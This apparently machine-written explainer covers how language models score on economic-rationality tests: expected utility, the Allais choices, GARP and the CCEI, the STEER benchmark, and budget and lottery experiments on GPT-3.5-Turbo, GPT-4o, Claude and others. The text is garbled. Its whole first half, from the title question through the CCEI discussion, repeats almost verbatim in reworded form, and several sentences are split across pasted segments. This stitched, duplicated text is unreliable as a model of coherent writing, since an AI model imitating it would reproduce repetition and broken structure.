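# Fine-tuning language models toward economic rationality versus human-like behaviour

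## What would make a language model economically rational, or human-like?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Companies have begun to use these models as agents that buy, plan and advise, and researchers in economics and psychology use them as stand-ins for human participants in experiments. A purchasing agent should not accept a series of trades that leaves its owner poorer with nothing gained, but a stand-in for human participants should make the mistakes people make. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can push a model toward choices that satisfy the axioms and payoff calculations of economic theory, or toward choices that match what people do. Decision theorists call an account of how people should choose normative and an account of how they do choose descriptive.

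### Training stages

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given an economics exam question, it may produce an answer or another exam question, since documents contain both.

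Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a base model follow instructions, reason or satisfy raters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rater or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Commercial assistants usually get some of each. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart explain that post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning with optimisation toward the answers that human raters prefer. They call the resulting models "aligned".

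Supervised fine-tuning toward economic rationality requires someone to write down the rational answer, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score answers. The score could come from a measure of inconsistency, such as the penalties that economists have proposed building from the axioms below.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Researchers who call a model rational may mean any of three things. The first is coherence, which means that the model's choices or probabilities are consistent with one another, whatever goals or beliefs they express. The second is payoff maximisation, which means that the model chooses the action with the highest expected payoff to itself. Economists call an imaginary agent who always does this *Homo economicus*. The third, used in some tests of rationality, is answering textbook problems correctly.

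A person can choose consistently without maximising her payoff. Suppose a woman can divide $10 between herself and a stranger, and she gives away half every time. Keeping everything would earn her twice as much, but her choices are coherent because she prefers an even split and always acts on that preference. Her neighbour gives half on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, in identical circumstances and for no reason he could name. Over the two days he keeps $15 and she keeps $10, but his choices are less consistent than hers.

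Answering correctly is different from being economically rational or human-like. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from 64 "elements of rationality", which range from addition to equilibria in complicated games. They generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of these elements. Each question needed exactly one correct option, so they used the axioms of expected utility as their standard. Where the axioms left the answer open, they assumed that an extra dollar is always worth the same, which makes the ideal agent indifferent to risk. A model therefore loses marks for taking $45 for certain over a coin flip for $100, although many people with coherent preferences would take the $45. Raman and colleagues chose their answers as an easily understood reference point and do not claim that they are right in every circumstance.

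A high score also doesn't show how a model will behave outside an exam. A model that can calculate the expected value of a gamble when a question calls for it might not choose that way when a user describes two job offers.

### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account of coherent choice under risk. A utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to an agent, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure utilities using the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method is to vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds it exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens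 at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so we cannot compare different people's utilities without further assumptions.

Why should anyone rank gambles this way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with four axioms about preferences:

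- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both with the same chance of some third thing. Whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to the choice between them.

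Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values, which could be its own money, a stranger's money or the number of trees in a park.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It now has what it started with, minus the fee, and a trader can repeat the cycle. The other axioms have weaker support. Many people see no need to have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, which counts against completeness. If preferences are simply read off choices, completeness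 holds automatically, because the agent always chooses something. That is the usual situation with a language model facing a list of options. Continuity can imply accepting some risk of death for $10, which people already do when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note, so the implication is less absurd than it sounds.

Independence is the axiom that people famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the participant chooses first between L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4:

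| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and then L3 over L4. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain, but when nothing is the most likely result of either gamble, the bigger prize seems worth a slightly greater risk. Yet the last column is the same for both gambles in each pair, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

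If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring L2 to L1 means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u(2,400) being greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse, so no utility function satisfies both preferences.

The same four gambles distinguish the possible training targets. L1 is worth $2,409 on average against $2,400 for L2, and L3 is worth $825 against $816 for L4, so an agent that maximises expected money takes L1 and L3. A coherent agent that dislikes risk may take L2 and L4. Choosing L2 and L3, Allais's pattern, is human-like, though not everyone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 participants, or 59%, showed this pattern. The sample was small, but other experiments in the 1960s and 1970s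 confirmed the effect. It is still disputed whether these people made a mistake, and some philosophers think the Independence axiom is mistaken instead.

### Consistency in budget choices

Testing the axioms on gambles requires carefully matched pairs, but economists have another method, revealed preference, which needs only a record of an agent's purchases, the prices it faced and its income. If the agent bought bundle of goods A when it could have afforded bundle B, it revealed a preference for A over B. These comparisons can form chains. If the agent also revealed a preference for B over C, then A counts as preferred to C.

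The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among these comparisons. If an agent has revealed, directly or through a chain of choices, that it prefers bundle X to bundle Y, it must never buy Y when X would have cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) stresses this equivalence, because once a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices could show that they are inconsistent with maximising a utility function.

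Take two goods and two shopping trips, each with an income of 10:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 8 | 10 |

On the first trip, the agent spent 10 on two units of the first good and four of the second, written (2,4), when (4,2) would have cost 8, so it revealed a preference for (2,4). On the second trip, it spent 10 on (4,2) when (2,4) would have cost 8, revealing the opposite preference. Both times it bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If it had bought (4,3) on the first trip and (3,4) on the second, there would be no contradiction, because each bundle would have cost 10 on the trip when the agent bought it and an unaffordable 11 on the other.

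GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one small slip is enough to fail it. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious the violation is. Calculating it means shrinking every budget by the same factor e, so that a purchase counts as rejecting another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. In the example, when e is 0.9, the threshold is 9 and the alternatives cost 8, so the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, the alternatives cost exactly as much as the shrunken budget, a tie which GARP allows. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears, which is 0.8 here. Consistent choices score 1.

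Many empirical papers would take that 0.8 to mean that the consumer wastes 20% of their income. That happens to be true in this example, because the agent could have bought the same bundles for 16 instead of 20 by swapping the two purchases. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 in which the swap would save 35%. It also describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who both switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set nine times out of ten and Bob alternates, so Alice is clearly steadier, but both score 0.8.

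*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the index is interpretable if worded carefully. A CCEI of 0.8 means that there is a utility function under which the agent could not, on any occasion, have done better while spending 20% less. Echenique accepts that wording, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about comparisons. His examples seem decisive to me on comparisons between close scores. A score of 0.97 does not show that a model is more rational than one scoring 0.95, let alone by how much.

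## What would make a language model economically rational, or human-like?

A language model produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Companies have begun to use these models as agents that buy, plan and advise, and researchers in economics and psychology use them as stand-ins for human participants in experiments. A purchasing agent should not accept a series of trades that leaves its owner poorer with nothing gained, but a stand-in should make the mistakes that people make. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, can aim at choices that satisfy the axioms and payoff calculations of economic theory, or at choices that match what people actually do. Decision theorists call an account of how people should choose normative and an account of how they do choose descriptive.

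### Training stages

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given an economics exam question, it may produce an answer or another exam question, since either can follow a question in the documents it was trained on.

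Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a base model follow instructions, reason or satisfy raters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rater or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart explain in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) that post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning with optimisation toward answers that human raters prefer. They call the resulting models "aligned".

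Training a model to be economically rational with supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write down the rational answers, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's answers. That score could come from a measure of inconsistency, such as a penalty for violating the axioms below.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Researchers who call a model rational may mean any of three things. The first is coherence, which means that the model's choices or probabilities are consistent with one another, whatever goals or beliefs they express. The second is payoff maximisation, which means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff to oneself. Economists call the imaginary agent who always does this *Homo economicus*. The third is giving correct answers to textbook problems, which some tests of rationality measure.

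Suppose a woman can divide $10 between herself and a stranger, and she gives away half every time. She doesn't maximise her payoff, because keeping everything would pay her twice as much. But her choices are coherent, because she prefers an even split to the alternatives and always acts on that preference. Her neighbour, in identical circumstances, gives half on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, for no reason he could name. He earns more than she does over the two days, but his choices are less consistent.

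Correctness is different from both economic rationality and human-likeness. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) based on 64 "elements of rationality", which range from addition to equilibria in complicated games. Its 24,500 multiple-choice questions cover 49 of these elements, and each has exactly one correct option. To decide which option was correct, Raman and colleagues used the axioms of expected utility. Where the axioms left the answer open, they assumed that an extra dollar is always worth the same, which makes the ideal agent indifferent to risk. A model therefore loses marks for taking $45 for certain over a coin flip for $100, although many people with coherent preferences would take the $45. Raman and colleagues say they chose their answers as an easily understood reference point and do not claim that these answers are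 right in every circumstance.

A high score also doesn't show how a model behaves outside an exam. A model that can calculate a gamble's expected value when a question calls for it might still choose by some other rule when a user simply describes two job offers.

### Expected utility and the Allais choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account of coherent choice under risk. A utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to an agent, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to find these numbers with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam at varying odds. If the two are equally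 attractive when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, and comparing different people's utilities requires further assumptions.

Why should anyone rank gambles this way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with four axioms about preferences:

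- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both with the same chance of some third thing. Whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to the choice between them.

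Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence exactly when the agent chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function can assign value to anything, including the agent's own money, a stranger's money or the number of trees in a park.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It now holds what it started with, less the fee, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Completeness is easier to doubt. Many people see no need to have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. If one infers preferences only from choices, completeness holds automatically because some choice always gets made,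 which is the usual situation with a language model facing a list of options. Continuity can imply accepting some risk of death for $10, which sounds absurd but is what people do when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

Independence is the axiom that people famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the participant chooses between L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4:

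| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and then L3 over L4. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain, but when nothing is already the most likely result, a slightly greater risk seems worth taking for the bigger prize. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both gambles, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

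If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring L2 to L1 means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u(2,400) being greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse, that 0.33 × u(2,500) is greater than 0.34 × u(2,400), so no utility function satisfies both preferences.

The same four gambles distinguish the possible training targets. L1 is worth $2,409 on average against $2,400 for L2, and L3 is worth $825 against $816 for L4, so an agent that maximises expected money takes L1 and L3. A coherent agent that dislikes risk may take L2 and L4. Taking L2 and L3, which is Allais's pattern, is human-like, though far from universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 participants (59%) showed this pattern. The sample was small,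 but other experiments of the 1960s and 1970s confirmed the effect. It is still disputed whether these people made a mistake, and some decision theorists fault Independence instead.

### Consistency in budget choices

Testing Independence requires carefully matched pairs of gambles. Economists also use revealed preference, a method that needs only a record of what an agent bought, at what prices and with what income. If the agent bought one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it revealed a preference for the bundle it bought. These preferences can be chained, so an agent that reveals a preference for X over Y, and for Y over Z, also counts as preferring X to Z.

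The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among these comparisons. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it prefers X to Y, it must never buy Y when X would have cost strictly less. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses the implication that once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices could show that it fails to maximise some utility function.

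Take two goods and two shopping trips, each with an income of 10:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 8 | 10 |

At prices (1,2), the agent spent its whole budget of 10 on the bundle (2,4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. It could have bought (4,2) for 8, so its choice revealed that it prefers (2,4) to (4,2). At prices (2,1), it spent 10 on (4,2) when (2,4) would have cost 8, which revealed the opposite preference. Both times it bought more of the more expensive good. Its choices would have been consistent if it had bought (4,3) at the first prices and (3,4) at the second, because each bundle would have cost 11 at the other prices, which is more than its budget.

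GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one small violation is enough to fail it. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how far the choices fall short. To calculate it, one shrinks every budget to the same fraction e of its size, so that a purchase counts as a rejection of another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. In the example, the alternatives cost 8. When e is 0.9, the threshold is 9 and the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, the threshold is also 8, and such ties do not violate GARP. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears, here 0.8. Consistent choices score 1.

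Many empirical papers would interpret that CCEI of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of their income. That happens to be right in this example, because the agent could have bought the same bundles for 16 instead of 20 by swapping the two purchases. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 in which the swap would save 35%. He also describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who switch between the same two sets of tastes. Both score 0.8, even though Alice, who acts on one set nine times out of ten, is steadier than Bob, who alternates between them.

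*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the CCEI, by far the most widely used index of its kind, as perfectly interpretable. Carefully stated, a CCEI of 0.8 means that there is a utility function by which the agent could not, on any occasion, have done better while spending 20% less. Echenique recommends similar wording, but his objection to rankings still applies. If one model scores 0.95 and another 0.97, the difference is poor evidence that the second has more stable preferences.

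The generous woman with her $10 passes GARP as easily as a selfish person does. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo sets of 25 budgets, each of 100 points to spend on two goods at random prices. In one version the goods were meat and tomatoes. In another they were a payment to the decision maker and a payment to a stranger. An agent that always makes those two payments equal can never violate GARP, because if it buys two different bundles, one contains more of both goods, and the agent buys that one whenever it can afford to. Its CCEI is 1, and so is that of an agent that keeps every point for itself. Distinguishing the two agents requires a separate estimate of their goals. Chen and colleagues estimated the weight placed on one's own payment, where 1 means pure selfishness.

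Probabilities can also be tested for coherence. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 together and always pay back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. Here too, coherence is a weak requirement. Andrews notes that a model that satisfies every axiom has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but "both could be terrible". For example, a forecaster who is 99% sure of rain in the Sahara tomorrow, and 1% sure of none, is coherent.

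### Measuring human-likeness

Comparing averages is the simplest way to check whether a model behaves like people, but it can mislead. If half of a group gives away nothing out of $10 and the other half gives away $5, a model that always gives $2.50 matches the group's mean but does not match any member's gift. In a milder case, Chen and colleagues estimated preferences for GPT-3.5-Turbo that differed only slightly from those of their human participants but varied much less.

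Another method correlates the probability a model gives to each option, across many problems, with the share of people who chose that option. Shapira and colleagues did this with 2,416 one-shot games and with 1,001 choices between two lotteries, each of which 28 to 31 people had faced. In games of several rounds, no two players share the same history, so they instead correlated the model's probability with a single person's decision, coded as 1 or 0. These correlations are inherently lower, because even when a model correctly gives an option a 70% probability, three people in ten will choose otherwise.

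Correlation measures how well a model's predictions follow the pattern of people's choices, but not how close they are to the actual rates. Suppose that 10%, 50% and 90% of people accept three different offers, and a model predicts 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation is perfect, but the model badly understates how much the offer affects acceptance.

The likelihood of individual responses is a stricter measure. It is calculated by averaging the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's actual response, and scores closer to zero are better. If 70% of people accept an offer, a model that predicts a 70% chance of acceptance averages about −0.61, and a model that predicts 50% averages −0.69. A model that predicts 99% averages about −1.39, the worst of the three, even though acceptance is the more common response. The measure therefore penalizes a model for treating the typical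 choice as the only choice. It requires records of individual people's responses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, now the largest collection of such records. It contains transcripts of whole experimental sessions from 208,021 participants, with nearly 26 million responses and details such as participants' age and nationality.

Researchers can also test whether a model makes particular human errors. Raman and colleagues let users of their benchmark choose the scoring rules, so a user can give high scores to models that reproduce human biases.

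### Playing and predicting

A model plays a game when it picks a move for itself, and predicts when it assigns probabilities to the moves that people might make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. A payoff maximiser therefore defects in a single round, but a good forecaster of human players may well give cooperation a substantial probability. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Shapira and colleagues point out that people depart from equilibrium systematically, so a model that always played the equilibrium strategy would predict them poorly. The same model could still do both tasks well, just as an economist can defect herself while forecasting that half of her students will cooperate.

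Experiments test the two abilities differently. Chen and colleagues had their model play by naming the bundle it chose. They instructed it to act as "a human decision maker" and to use its best judgment, so it is unclear whether it was meant to choose well or to choose as a person would. Shapira and colleagues had models predict people's decisions. They gave each model the rules of a game, the participant's role and the history up to just before the person's decision. They then read off the probabilities of the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", without having the model write anything.

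For a base model, playing a game is nearly the same as predicting how a player would act, because the model continues the game's transcript by predicting what the player does next. A post-trained model may treat the same transcript as a request to decide. One of the alternative wordings that Shapira and colleagues tried explicitly instructed the model to predict what a human would do.

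## How do models choose before anyone trains them for rationality?

Researchers have tested many commercial and open models with no extra training toward economic theory. Such a model can make almost perfectly consistent budget choices and still give the typical human answer to a question about gambles. Its score also depends on the question's wording and on whether the model reasons before answering.

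### GPT-3.5-Turbo's budget choices

The best-known result dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. Besides the food and sharing budgets, Chen and colleagues gave it budgets for two risky assets, only one of which would pay out, at even odds, and for money today or in a month. They repeated each set of 25 budgets 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample. These are the average CCEIs:

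| What the points bought | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, prices reworded | GPT-3.5-Turbo, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, at least 81 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no violation of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The budgets could detect inconsistency, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. The model's lead over people is statistically significant, but the gaps are too small to show which has the steadier preferences.

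The last two columns show much larger differences. The original prompt stated prices as "1 point = X units", and the reworded one used "Y points = 1 unit". Although the budgets were otherwise identical, the rewording meant that the model's purchases of risky assets and of money now or later hardly responded to prices. When it divided money between itself and a stranger, it even tended to give relatively more to whichever of the two was more expensive to pay. Offering eleven points on the budget line, instead of letting the model name any bundle, also lowered its scores. Both changes made people less consistent too, but by less.

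Telling the model to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with an elementary school education did not change its consistency, although people's consistency does vary with such characteristics. Chen and colleagues also ran the main experiment at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer, so the 100 runs are more like one person taking the test 100 times than a sample of 100 people.

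### Simple rules that score 1

Someone who spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, passes GARP perfectly, because her choices maximise the product of the two quantities, which is a well-behaved utility function. She would also pass the extra check that Chen and colleagues made, which was whether demand for a good falls as its price rises. But she needs no opinion about meat or tomatoes to follow this rule, and could apply it to goods she had never heard of.

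GPT-3.5-Turbo followed a slightly different rule. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with two main parameters: the weight on one good and a curvature that measures how readily the buyer switches to the cheaper good. At a curvature of 0 the buyer spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, as in the half split, and at a curvature of 1 with equal weights the buyer spends everything on the cheaper good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's estimated curvature was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four domains, and its weights were between 0.50 and 0.51.

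A buyer with a weight and a curvature of exactly one half divides points in proportion to what each point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, this buyer puts 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. The model's estimates don't prove that it followed this rule, but they are close to one half and nearly the same for a stranger's income, next month's money and tomatoes. People's estimates differed much more between domains, with a weight of 0.74 on their own payment over a stranger's but only 0.51 on money today over money in a month. The model's consistency therefore looks more like the result of a single way of dividing numbers than of separate preferences in each of the four domains.

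Chen and colleagues suggest that the reworded prices were unfamiliar, so the model relied on phrases such as "50-50 split" that are common in text about dividing things. That can't be the whole explanation, because either splitting the points strictly in half or buying equal quantities of both goods would have kept the model's CCEI at 1. The model must have been inconsistent in applying whatever rule it used.

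### Later models and harder choices

By 2025 the larger models had lost some of this sensitivity. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing budgets with two large models, GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The large models averaged at least 0.994 in both domains, even when they had to pick from 21 fixed options or answer all 25 budgets in a single reply.

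The small models held up less well when one prompt contained all 25 budgets. Llama's average on the sharing budgets fell from 0.968 to 0.756, and Qwen's on the risky assets fell from 0.980 to 0.739. Wang and colleagues did not include the reworded prices in their main conditions, so their results don't show whether larger models have also overcome that weakness. GPT-4o's high score does not mean that it maximised its own payoff, since in a separate game it gave away exactly half its money every time.

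Dividing points between two goods is an easy test. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied revealed preference to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose among 100 combinations of answers on a kind of budget line, so moving closer to its ideal answer on one question could mean moving further from its ideal answer on another.

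The 100 options might not include the combination that a consistent model would have chosen, so Seror did not require perfect consistency and compared each model's choices with random choices from the same options. Of 39 models, seven were more consistent than 95% of the random datasets. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the seven probably did have fairly stable moral preferences, but most of the 39 were not clearly more consistent than random choice. The seven included a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that may have passed by chance.

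### Preferences and beliefs

Budget tests of this kind don't check Independence, the axiom that people violate in Allais's choices. Checking it requires choices between lotteries, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) frames its evaluation of models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in those terms. Psychologists have spent decades collecting questions on which people violate expected utility, and economists have now put many of these questions to language models.

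Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen such questions, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs. One of the preference questions comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, the best-known descriptive account of choice under risk. It has two parts:

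- You have been given $1,000. Do you want another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000?
- You have been given $2,000. Do you want to lose $500 for certain, or take an even chance of losing $1,000?

Both parts offer the same final outcomes, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first part but gamble in the second, because they treat the first as a gain and the second as a loss. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this human answer all 100 times. Meta's Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both parts all 100 times, which Bini and colleagues count as the rational answer. They classify gambling in both parts as "other", which is a little strict, since someone who enjoys risk and gambles both times is just as coherent.

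On preference questions in general, the newer large models gave fewer rational and more human-like answers than their predecessors. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, while Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Larger models also gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones of the same generation, but the corresponding rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The comparison by size is also somewhat unreliable because the sizes of most commercial models are unofficial estimates. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 without a figure for its size.

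The trend was the opposite on belief questions, which test reasoning about probability and evidence. One tests for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

Two tasks closer to finance showed a similar split. In one, models looked at a chart of a random series and forecast its next values. People tend to overestimate how long a high or low value will last. The smaller models made this mistake, while the larger ones were nearly accurate about the next value. But the larger models made it too when they forecast five steps ahead, and when the prompt explained how the series was generated, which doesn't change people's forecasts. In the other task, models saw a stock's price chart and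 decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on how visually striking the past price movements were, as people's do, although for the GPT models one of the two measures showed no significant difference.

To explain why preferences and beliefs move in opposite directions, Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the preference answers more human-like, while more data and computing power helped with the belief questions, which have statistically correct answers. All 12 models had been trained on human or AI feedback, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training. A simpler possibility is that the belief questions resemble exam problems, and larger models are better at exams.

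Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by changing the prompt. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the increase on belief questions was only weakly significant. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

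More elaborate prompts worked worse. On the three questions from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Another prompt summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes they documented. This cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20, so describing an error to a model can evidently make the error more likely.

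### Scores on STEER

Raman and colleagues designed their STEER benchmark to find out which parts of economic reasoning a model can do. They sorted their elements of rationality into four groups:

- Foundations, such as arithmetic, probability and logic.
- Decisions by a single agent, such as choosing between lotteries or ignoring money already spent.
- Decisions among several agents, which covers game theory.
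- Decisions on behalf of others, such as counting votes or choosing an auction.

The harder elements depend on simpler ones. To remove bad strategies from a game, for example, a model has to read the payoff table and work out what the other player believes. A user can therefore trace a failure on a hard element back to a simpler one.

For each element, Raman and colleagues wrote templates by hand, each with instructions and an example question, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate many variations. The questions differ in subject (such as job offers or medical devices) and in difficulty, which the researchers express as school grades. Two people checked a random tenth of the questions and accepted 98.5% of them.

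Of the 14 models, all from 2023 or earlier, GPT-4 Turbo did best with 63.6% correct, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 61.7%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did well on the easy questions but only about as well as guessing from grade 9 upwards. It scored below guessing on questions that gave the other player's move and asked for the reply with the highest payoff. Answering these only requires reading a table and picking the larger number, so the low score may reflect trouble with tables more than a failure of strategy.

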